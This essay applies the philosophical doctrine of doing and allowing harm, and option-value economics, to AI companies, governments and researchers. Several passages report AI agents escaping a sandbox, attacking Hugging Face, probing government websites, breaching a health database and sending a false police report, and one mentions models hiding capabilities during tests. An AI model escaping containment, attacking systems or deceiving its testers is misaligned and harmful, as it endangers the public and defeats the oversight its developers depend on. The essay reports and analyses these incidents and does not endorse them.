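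One can also accept the argument and reject the doctrine. Woollard holds that her opponents must deny that anything, even a person's own body, genuinely belongs to anyone. Consequentialists, who judge acts entirely by their outcomes, may be willing to deny this. They can still say that societies do better when people control their own bodies, though this would justify that control only as long as it led to better outcomes.

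Frances Kamm looks instead at what the victim loses. If I do not rescue a drowning swimmer, she loses only the life she would have had through my help, whereas if I hold a swimmer under the water, she loses a life she would have had without me. Kamm argues that people have a stronger claim, against a given agent, to what they have independently of that agent's current efforts. A second feature of letting die is that it can be prevented only by interfering with the person who would otherwise let it happen. Some killings share these features, for example when the victim is alive only because of the killer's continuing help, and Kamm thinks such killings are morally equivalent to letting die. On her view, the distinction between killing and letting die matters because of features that usually, but not always, accompany it.

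### Smith and Jones in the bathroom

In the best-known attack on the doctrine, published in 1975, James Rachels described two men who each stand to inherit a fortune if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes to the bathroom meaning to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. Since the only difference between them is that Smith kills the boy and Jones lets him die, Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. If most killings are worse, it must be because of something else, such as the killer's motives.

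Shelly Kagan has no sympathy for the doctrine, but he thinks this reasoning is faulty. Rachels assumed that if a factor matters in one pair of cases, it will make the same difference in every pair. That would be true if we worked out the moral status of an act by adding up points for each factor. But factors might combine in some other way, such as by multiplying, and then a factor could make a large difference in most cases and none where another factor was zero. Kagan also noticed that the method supports contradictory conclusions. The two cases about Charlie are as well matched as the two about the bath, and they seem to show that the difference between doing and allowing harm does matter.

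Quinn answers that Rachels tested the wrong claim. The doctrine says that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and neither Smith nor Jones has any justification. Quinn compared this with the right to privacy, which is easier for the police to override than for a neighbour. The police can enter your home without your permission for reasons that would not be good enough for a neighbour, but if they break in for no good reason, that is at least as bad as a neighbour doing it. In the same way, killing can be harder to justify than letting die even if an unjustified letting die is as bad as an unjustified killing.

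Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equal. She thinks that if killing the man responsible were the only way to bring the boy back to life, we could permissibly kill Smith but not Jones. Scott Hill adds a man who finds the boy already drowning and could let him die, but kills him instead. Hill thinks this man is worse than Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Not everyone will have these reactions, so Quinn's answer is safer, because it accepts that Smith and Jones seem equally bad and explains why.

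Kagan's objection also limits what defenders of the doctrine can prove with cases like Charlie's. As Woollard admits in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, such cases show at most that many people treat the distinction as important. Defenders need an argument like the one about belonging to show that people are right to do so.

The trolley problem is a harder test. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may turn it, although that means killing one person rather than letting five die. Derek Parfit used the case to argue that it makes no difference which group a threat is heading towards. Kamm replied by imagining five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, it would not matter whether the bystander turned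 the trolley. But turning it would plainly be wrong. So if the bystander may kill one to save five, this must be despite the difference between killing and letting die. Defenders must still explain why the bystander may turn the trolley when the rescue worker may not push the boulder. Thomson eventually decided that the bystander may not turn it either, because few of us would turn it onto ourselves to save the five.

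### The Paralysis Argument

In all these cases the agent knows who will be harmed. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, consider harms that nobody can foresee, and argue that the doctrine then leads to an absurd conclusion. Southan, in *Summary*, an overview of their paper, sets out six assumptions:

1. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm.
2. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for doing an equal amount of good. Without this assumption, it might be permissible to run over someone on a narrow path in order to reach five people before the tide drowns them, since driving on does good as well as harm.
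3. Doing good is no better than letting the same good happen. If you could save one person with the last vial of a drug, or leave it for someone who will save five, you should leave it.
4. The moral importance of what we do lies mostly in its indirect, long-run effects.
5. We have no reason to expect that those effects will include significantly more benefit than harm.
6. If we keep still, we allow the long-run future to happen rather than bringing it about.

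The assumption about long-run effects depends on how easily our actions can change who is born. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. That child will affect other conceptions, and in time some of the people who exist because of the drive will cause fatal crashes and others will save lives. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that a single trip may not change who is born, but they think the risk is high enough for their purposes.

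They compare the trip to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A result below the average saves a life, any other result kills someone, and the person who rolls gets a dollar. They think anyone who accepts the usual constraints on doing harm must refuse to roll.

Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Let a death count as −2 if you cause it and −1 if you allow it, and let a life saved count as +1 in either case. Suppose that each indirect effect is equally likely to be a death or a rescue. Each effect of going out is then worth ½ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = −½ on average, while each effect of staying still is worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0. If the trip has 1,000 such effects, their expected total is −500, which the benefit of getting groceries is too small to offset. Even saving a child's life on the way would add only one point, and the child's survival would have many indirect effects of its own.

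It seems to follow that we should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and take that as a reason to think the usual view of doing harm needs to change.

They also answer three objections. The first is that we may ignore very unlikely harms. They reply that no single cut-off will work, because a risk that seems negligible when one life is at stake does not seem negligible when a million are. The second is that we do not do harm when it comes about through other people's choices. But it seems wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator even if he could buy them elsewhere. The third is that the chain of causes is long and obscure. But if you press a button on a mysterious machine with millions of parts and someone dies as a result, you have killed that person.

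They are less sure that staying still always counts as allowing harm, given cases like the man sitting on someone's chest. But they suspect that any other way of avoiding responsibility for the future, such as never making a plan and giving in to every impulse, would be almost as bad.

They think the most promising way out is to work for the long-run future, for instance by helping to prevent human extinction. The expected benefits might then be large enough to justify the harms. But this would permit only actions with that aim, so "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Many people reject consequentialism because it demands too much of them, and this way out would be little less demanding.

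*The Paralysis of Deontology? (2021)*, a blog post about the argument, discusses a less drastic remedy that David O'Brien suggested, based on the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine distinguishes harm that we intend, or use as a means, from harm that we merely foresee. A constraint that covered only intended harm would let a shopper go out, because the shopper does not intend any future car crashes. But it would not explain why it is wrong to run over the person on the narrow path, whose death would also be a side effect. In *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, Woollard argues that people who reject consequentialism need both double effect and the doctrine of doing and allowing, or replacements for them.

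### Risk before the event

In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) offers a reply that keeps the doctrine and still permits everyday acts such as shopping. The reply depends on each person's ex ante risk, meaning the risk they face before anyone acts.

Suppose that Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is likely to fall. This creates a new danger for the drivers below. Suppose instead that a rock is already on the rail, and Ann replaces it with an identical one. The new rock will probably fall at a different moment than the old one would have, and hit a different car. If it does, Ann has done harm to that car's driver, but she has not increased the risk to anyone.

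Unruh thinks a trip to the supermarket is like replacing the rock, because for any person who will live 200 years from now, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. On this view, the reason against doing harm is much weaker than usual. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh explores the more precise claim that when behaviour raises nobody's risk, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the invented numbers above, a death you cause would then count as −1 instead of −2, and going out would total 0, the same as staying at home.

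MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered a similar reply, and they rejected it because of a case from Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian if stopping would result in the deaths of a greater number of patients on board. The ambulance would improve every resident's chance of survival, yet buying it seems wrong.

Unruh answers that the constraint applies to each kind of harm separately, not to a person's overall prospects. The ambulance would increase everyone's risk of being run over and killed, even though it would reduce their risk of dying for lack of treatment. Similarly, a company that sells a product that causes one type of cancer cannot excuse itself on the grounds that the product prevents another. Unruh would not object if the town bought an ordinary extra ambulance and trained its drivers well enough to offset the added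 danger on the roads.

Much then depends on how we sort harms into kinds. If every death that follows a road accident is the same kind of harm, the ruthless ambulance might reduce the risk of that harm, and the town could justifiably buy the ambulance after all. But if a death caused by someone who exists because of my shopping trip is a separate kind, every trip increases the risk of that kind of harm, and paralysis returns. Unruh needs a way of sorting harms that is neither this broad nor this narrow, and a reason to accept it other than that it gives the right answers.

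The enchanted dice are also a problem for this reply. Suppose they kill by heart attack and save people from heart attacks, and everyone is equally likely to be the person killed or the person saved. Rolling them would not change anyone's risk of a heart attack, so Unruh's principle seems to permit it. Someone who still thinks it wrong to roll them for a dollar must believe that it matters whether the roller will have killed somebody, even if nobody was in greater danger beforehand.

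Unruh doubts that this view gives people a reason not to act. Suppose an official is running a mass vaccination, and some of the vials in the store are contaminated. A second store has the same proportion of bad vials, but using it would take slightly less paperwork. Switching to it would change who falls ill but not anyone's risk, and Unruh thinks it is permissible. Those who fall ill may have a claim to compensation even if the official was right to switch. Whether the case is convincing probably depends on one's view of the dice example.

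## Which decisions about AI count as doing and which as allowing

Foot, Quinn and Bennett developed their accounts using examples about boulders, trains and slugs, and did not apply them to AI companies. Extending the accounts to AI requires judging how closely the AI cases resemble those examples, and a philosopher could accept an account but reject the comparison. The accounts mostly agree that a company training a model counts as doing something and that a stranger who fails to object does not. Many postponed decisions fall between these two cases.

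### Developers

A company that trains a model hires the engineers, rents the chips and starts the run. On Foot's account, it initiates a sequence and then sustains it. On Woollard's, a chain of positive facts would connect the engineers' work to any harm the model caused. If the model never hurts anyone, the company has done no harm, though it may have taken a risk it had no right to take.

It is less clear whether postponing a decision counts as doing or allowing. Suppose the directors put off a decision about safeguards from March to June. They give no new orders, and the model keeps training under orders they gave in January. Quinn's train example suggests that this may still be doing. The passenger could stop the train but lets it run someone over in order to get where it is going. The directors could likewise stop the training but want its result. They have less excuse than the passenger,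 because they started the training and their staff keep it running.

Some executives might appeal to Quinn's exception for a passenger who would not mind someone else stopping the train, but it doesn't seem to apply if they want their own company to keep developing AI as long as its rivals do. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division all said in September that AI development needs to slow down, and that the industry's proposals depend on cooperation and, to an extent, regulation. An executive could sincerely welcome a law that stopped every company and still object to one that stopped only theirs.

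Developers can stop their training runs. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again after its agents probed government websites, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company must have resumed training between the two pauses, and restarting a run is as clearly an act as starting one.

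Whether the developer does the harm may also depend on how we think of the model. If the model is like a boulder, the developer who set it rolling does the harm. If it is more like the murderer in Hosein's airport, its own choices come between the developer and the victim. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* takes the first view of an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The complaint calls this OpenAI's attack and alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard thinks that how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that society has not yet established.

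### Governments

A government that passes no law on AI forbears to prevent whatever harm the law would have stopped. If it also gives a developer a grant, and the work would otherwise have slowed or stopped, then in Foot's terms it helps to sustain the sequence that leads to the harm. Buying the finished model has a similar effect, because the prospect of a large customer gives developers a reason to build it. Hosein argued that a government does not authorise something merely by failing to forbid it. A licence, however, does authorise the work, and it removes a legal barrier.

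Encouragement is harder to classify as doing or allowing. Huamani and Chan describe American companies as competing with the blessing of a White House that wants to stay ahead of China. Giving that blessing is an act, but it contributes to the danger only if the companies would have moved more slowly without it, which would be hard to establish.

A government can do harm and allow it at the same time. If its legislature postpones an AI bill in the same month that its defence ministry signs a contract for a new model, the doctrine of doing and allowing might help to excuse the postponement but not the contract.

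### Researchers

A university researcher who spends the year studying whether to support a pause at most allows harm, and only if they could have taken a step that would have made some difference. The foundation from the opening example is in a similar position, unless its endowment holds newly issued shares that helped finance a developer. Either could also come to do harm rather than allow it. For example, a researcher who publishes a cheaper way to train models has contributed to the models that developers build with it, whatever the purpose of the research.

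People disagree much more about safety researchers who work inside a frontier developer. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building these systems believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk above 10% within ten years. Trent regards Anthropic's warnings as marketing. But if both men meant what they said, they agreed about the danger and still made different choices about working there.

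Such a researcher arguably does harm because their work helps the company produce and sell models. Customers are more willing to buy a model that follows instructions reliably, and a convincing safety test may bring a release forward. But the researcher may be providing a safeguard that would not otherwise exist, in which case staying reduces the danger and resigning would withdraw help.

The same job can fit both descriptions, so it seems better to classify the tasks. Someone who looks for dangerous behaviour in a finished model, with the authority to delay its release, is mostly building a barrier. Someone who makes the model better at long tasks is helping build the product, even if their team has "safety" in its name. This classification doesn't settle whether either person should stay in their job. A researcher who adds a little to the danger but reduces it a great deal may have an excellent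 justification, though under the doctrine they would need a stronger one than if they were only allowing harm.

### "Someone else would build it anyway"

Developers often defend their work by saying that others would do it instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

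Howard-Snyder devised a case that is harder to explain away than the earlier one of Franz, the torturer whose colleague Hans would have taken his place. An assassin named Sassan is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan fires, and Victor dies. Most of what Sassan could have done would have led to Victor's death, so Bennett's test seems to imply that Sassan only let Victor die, even though he plainly killed him.

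Bennett replied that Sassan was responsible for Victor's dying at that moment rather than slightly later. Howard-Snyder changed the story so that Baxter, who is closer or has a faster gun, would have killed Victor at exactly the same time if Sassan had not, and Sassan still kills him. By the same reasoning, a developer that releases a dangerous model is not a bystander, even if a rival would have released an identical one that day.

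Kagan showed that asking what would have happened without a person can mislead in the opposite direction too. A king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, yet the king lets him die rather than kills him.

Whether someone else would step in can still matter to the decision. Unruh argues that behaviour can count as harming either by contributing causally to a harm or by making a difference to whether it happens. Franz contributes to the death but makes no difference to it. Similarly, a developer with a perfect substitute would contribute to a catastrophe that it couldn't have prevented by stopping. It would still have a reason not to take part, but it would not have the further reason that stopping would save people.

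Unruh's view about risk might give developers a better argument. A developer might claim that it has raised nobody's risk because its model only replaces a rival's, just as Ann only swapped one rock on the motorway bridge for another. But Franz raised nobody's risk either, since Hans was ready, and it is hard to believe that this weakened his reason not to torture. Perhaps the difference is that Franz meant to kill and the developer does not. Even then, the argument works only if the rival's model would have been just as dangerous and would have arrived just as soon. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an additional firm makes everyone hurry, so its entry adds risk instead of just replacing a rival's.

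Amodei's main defence is that how people build AI matters, as well as whether they do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on safeguards, testing and a willingness to hold models back. This is an argument for doing something dangerous because others would do it worse. It could be a good justification for building AI if the estimates of risk are right, but building it would still count as doing rather than allowing.

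Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careless company working alone would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe. A careful company then enters, with an even chance of finishing first and a 5% risk if it does. The average risk falls to 7.5%. But if competition makes both companies hurry, adding 3 percentage points to each risk, the average becomes (8 + 13)/2 = 10.5%, which is higher than the original 10%. The careful company's entry reduces the risk only if the hurry adds less than 2.5 points to each.

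The argument is also weaker as a defence of speed. Huamani and Chan quote Amodei as saying that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. If so, the fear of losing to a rival can't justify going as fast as possible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. A leading developer can at least support rules that would restrain its rivals, just as Sassan could have turned his gun on Baxter. A developer that opposes such rules has less right to say it has no choice.

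### Removing a barrier

Some decisions about AI take away a protection that already exists or is on its way. Foot called this enabling harm and counted it as a way of allowing harm. Quinn and Bennett counted it as doing harm. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thought it could be either.

Suppose a person leaps from a burning building, and a firefighter sets up a net underneath and then leaves. If the person's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy seems to have killed the person. But suppose your accountant misunderstands you and is about to give a tenth of your income to save people in a poor village. If you phone to stop the payment and the villagers die, you have let them die, even though you acted.

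According to McMahan, someone who removes a barrier merely allows the harm if they provided the barrier themselves and it either needs their continuing support or is not yet in operation. Otherwise they do harm. McMahan wrote about nets and respirators, so applying his conditions to pledges and laws extends his view.

| Decision | Did the remover provide the barrier? | Does it sustain itself? | Is it in operation? | Result |
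|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company drops its own pledge to pause | Yes | No | Only if it has already paused | Allowing, at first sight |
| A legislature delays its own rules before they apply | Yes | Partly | No | Allowing |
| A government overrides another's law | No | Partly | Either way | Doing |

The result for the company is misleading. A pledge to pause needs the company's continuing support, so dropping it looks like stopping the payment to the village. But the villagers were in danger from poverty, whereas the pledge protects people from the company's own models. A better comparison is a man standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck. If the executioner owns the trap door, McMahan's conditions may imply that pulling the lever only allows the man to die, which is absurd. Samuel Rickless, who counts removing a barrier as allowing harm, replies that pulling the lever creates a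 threat where none existed. A company that drops its pledge and resumes training also creates the danger that the pledge protected people from. The California Attorney General similarly alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models.

Whether a legislature does harm or allows it can depend on when it acts. Connecticut's AI law of May 2026 takes effect in stages, beginning on 1 October (Faegre Drinker, *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act Brings New Rules for Developers and Businesses*, 2026). Under McMahan's conditions, postponing a provision that had not yet begun to apply would count as allowing any resulting harm. Repealing a provision already in effect is harder to classify, because a law needs no further vote to stay in force but does little unless the state pays people to enforce it.

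It makes no difference whether the legislators who delay a rule are the ones who passed it. McMahan accepted that people can act as a team, so a second firefighter may move a net that the first one set up. But his conditions don't include whether anyone is relying on the barrier. If firefighters announce that a net is coming and someone jumps, they can hardly act as though they had never promised it. A hospital that bought AI software because it expected the new rules to cover that software could object to a delay on similar grounds.

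A government that overrides another government's law removes a barrier it did not provide, so under McMahan's conditions it counts as doing harm, whether or not the law is in force. The national government might answer that it and the state are on the same team, but this is hard to maintain when the state objects. Rickless would also disagree with McMahan. He thinks the enemy's malice distorts our reaction to the case in which he removes the net, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five others would only be allowing a death. A government that wanted a single set of rules for the whole country could compare itself to the passer-by.

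Other philosophers treat removing a barrier as a separate category. Timothy Hall thinks its moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource in question. For a law, the question would presumably be which government has the constitutional authority to make the rules. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think we must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. On their view, overriding a law would be harder to justify than never passing one, but easier to justify than training the model.

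Companies can try to remove barriers too. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that in April 2026 xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, asked a court to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act, which xAI argues is unconstitutional. Colorado provided that barrier, so under McMahan's conditions xAI could not describe removing it as merely allowing harm. But if the law violates xAI's rights, Hall's question about who has a right to the resource matters, and xAI may have been justified in suing.

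### The poisoner who could still warn the victim

Some people who now worry about AI helped to speed it up. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have discussed a simpler version of this situation. A woman poisons a teapot in the morning, knowing that a man drinks from it every afternoon. By lunchtime, she only has to decide whether to warn him. Hanna argues that if she stays silent, she fails to prevent what she did that morning from becoming a killing, but she does not kill him by staying silent.

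Hanna thinks letting oneself do harm is worse than ordinarily allowing harm, but not as bad as doing harm. If the poisoner can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning, she must warn the man, although normally she should save the five. But she may not drive over an unconscious person on a mountain path to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the poison. If letting herself kill were equivalent to killing, she should presumably kill the one to avoid killing the five.

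A researcher whose published method made frontier models cheaper to train is like the poisoner in that the work is already done, but some of the harm may still be avoidable. The comparison suggests that this researcher has more reason to spend the year reducing the danger than a colleague who never worked on AI. It also implies that having contributed to the danger would not give anyone permission to hurt innocent people to undo it.

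The researcher's duty to speak out is probably weaker than the poisoner's duty to warn. The poisoner knew about the poison, acted alone and can save the man with a sentence. The researcher may have foreseen no danger, was one of thousands, and might make little difference by speaking out. Other employees are still building the models, like a poisoner who is still pouring. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development, so signing it was a kind of warning. If the signatories went on building more capable models afterwards, they were also still adding to the danger, and the warning would not justify that by itself.

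Persson doubts that we can make sense of these judgments. It seems self-indulgent to him to care more about the victims of our own past acts than about other people's victims, and he finds it mysterious that what we are doing now should matter more than what we did earlier. Unruh thinks such cases are common and gives the example of deciding whether to mitigate climate change caused by our past emissions. That example supports the modest conclusion that people who helped to create a danger from AI have a special reason to help reduce it, even if we can't say exactly how strong the reason is.

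### Risk and consent

The poison in the teapot is sure to kill, but nobody knows whether frontier AI will cause a catastrophe. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks how much risk a company may impose on everyone else. In his example, you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks if he should try to jump the gap. You would obviously refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

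Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. A new model can do far more good than saving five minutes, but a catastrophe could kill eight billion people rather than four people, and nobody can reliably estimate its probability. The driver also asked his passengers, while Altman had asked almost none of the people at risk. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver. The size of the benefit surely favors release, though, and would matter a good deal if AI saved millions of lives.

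The absence of a catastrophe after OpenAI released GPT-5 does not show that the risk was acceptable, just as landing safely on the far side of the bridge would not vindicate the driver. Häggström makes the same point about the first nuclear test in 1945. The physicists thought the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but they had not completely ruled it out when they went ahead.

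One objection is that nearly everything we do imposes some risk on others, and Häggström agrees. He would let the driver attempt a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing them all, and he points out that even crossing a street could set off a chain of events ending in disaster. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. So the amount of risk has to matter. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this deserves serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

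The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

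He puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, which others dispute, and argues that developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that their tests can show this. Testers can't try every situation, and a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers also have to run a model before they know whether it is safe to run. A year later, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which supports this last concern.

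Unruh's defence of everyday acts such as shopping, which raise nobody's risk, does not cover AI developers. A company that builds a system with a substantial chance of killing everyone raises people's risk, unless a perfect substitute would take the company's place or the company lowers other risks of the same kind by at least as much.

Consent could make a large risk permissible, as it does when a patient agrees to surgery. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that almost no big project could go ahead if everyone affected had a veto, and that without one some people will bear the risk without having agreed to it. A pause raises the same difficulty, since a patient hoping for a cure from AI could not veto it. Häggström concludes that the companies need collective democratic consent, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025 he thought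 no such consent existed.

His standard applies to governments as well as companies. A government that postpones a law leaves its citizens exposed to a risk they may never have accepted. Voters can remove that government at the next election, so it has a better claim to decide for them than any company does, but people in other countries have no vote.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to treat frontier AI development itself as a wrong and to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

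The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a harm to public health and enjoyment, and cite both past incidents and possible future harm. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face and several later incidents, in which AI agents allegedly got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped".

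The complaint also uses the companies' own words. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The limits of insurance matter to the argument about consent because the prospect of compensation is one reason people tolerate risks that others impose on them.

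The plaintiffs are suing the companies that build the models, and they describe building them as the harmful conduct, so they do not need to prove that omissions are as bad as acts. They also reject the replacement argument, complaining that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable. Their difficulty is justifying the order they want, a halt to all frontier development, with the harms they can document. A false police report is a good reason to demand better safeguards, but the case for a halt depends mostly on what future models might do.

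Several states have made narrower demands, which a company could in principle satisfy while continuing to build AI. California's suit faults OpenAI for developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Florida has asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

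In another lawsuit, AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If a court struck down such an agreement, it would remove a barrier that the companies had provided, so by McMahan's conditions it would do more than allow any harm that followed. The companies would still be free to slow down separately. According to Huamani and Chan, Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

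## The view that waiting is justified by what it teaches

The doctrine of doing and allowing could at most excuse the foundation's year of study. Many defenders of waiting make the bolder claim that the staff will decide better next January than they could today, and that the improvement will be worth more than the lost year. This claim does not depend on any view about acts and omissions, because the staff can accept that waiting is a choice like any other and defend it by its results.

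### Option value

Economists developed this argument to analyze decisions about nature. Suppose a government owns a forest that it could clear for farmland. It knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied most of its species. The government can't bring the forest back once it's cleared, but if it waits, it can still clear the forest later, when it knows more. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value."

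The idea goes back to two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest to explain what they added. An ordinary analysis compares clearing the forest with keeping it for ever, and leaves out the option of keeping it for now and deciding later. When the analysis includes that option, clearing the forest now requires a stronger case, even if the government doesn't mind taking risks.

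*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 today, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100, so building it now brings an expected profit of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has an even chance of paying $800 for an income worth $1,650. The expected profit is then 0.5 × $850 = $425 next year, or $386 today. This is more than $300, so the firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable.

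Dixit and Pindyck drew a general rule from such cases in their 1994 textbook. A firm that invests gives up its option to wait and should count the value of that option as part of the cost. Here the full cost of building now is $800 plus $386, which is more than the factory is worth.

The rule doesn't always favour delay. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because a year of lost sales would outweigh the chance of avoiding a mistake. Waiting is also worth less if a rival might take the market in the meantime. As the OECD chapter notes, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Later economists found that the result holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices and can fail when the decision-maker can also choose how much to invest. A government that could start with a mild restriction on AI may therefore have less reason to wait than one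 that must choose between a severe restriction and none.

### When waiting is irreversible too

The firm loses only a year's income by waiting. A government that waits to restrict AI lets development continue, and some of what developers do in that year, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be undone. Option value is therefore a reason both for and against waiting, because waiting keeps open the choice of whether to restrict AI but may reduce what a restriction can achieve.

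Environmental economists met the same difficulty with pollution. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that a policy to cut emissions involves two kinds of irreversibility, which "work in opposite directions". A power company can't get back the money it spends on cleaner equipment, which is a reason to wait, but pollution can do lasting damage, which is a reason to act now.

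In Pindyck's example, a policy would end emissions of a pollutant at a cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. If the choice were now or never, the government should adopt the policy, which would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion. But it could wait ten years and act only if the damage rises to $30 a ton. Waiting would save $1.330 billion in expected costs and add $1.243 billion in expected damage, so it is better by $87 million.

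Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result. Acting now is better by $162 million if the pollutant breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, and by $98 million if the government could recover 90% of the policy's cost by cancelling it after ten years. So under the same uncertainty, either acting or waiting can be better, depending on which mistake would be harder to undo.

A further result is that greater uncertainty increases the advantage of waiting, which seems to count against people who want to act on AI because the uncertainty is so great. If the future damage might be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the average stays the same, but the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. Pindyck explains that only the good outcome affects the comparison. If the damage turns out to be high, the government will adopt the policy anyway, but if there is no damage, a government that waited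 has saved $2 billion. This reasoning assumes that the government can still act effectively after bad news. It can't do so in the worst outcomes for AI, such as human extinction or the loss of control over AI systems, so the result gives little support to waiting in those cases.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that by the time people properly understand what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. A regulator who waits for proof may therefore find that strong measures have become less effective, or no longer work, by the time the proof is available.

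Economists have also studied the irreversibility of AI development directly. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways of finding out whether a technology is dangerous. People can learn by doing, which means developing the technology further or using it more widely, or they can wait for the effects of what already exists to appear. Waiting delays the benefits, but learning by doing is risky because, in their model, nobody can scale the technology back.

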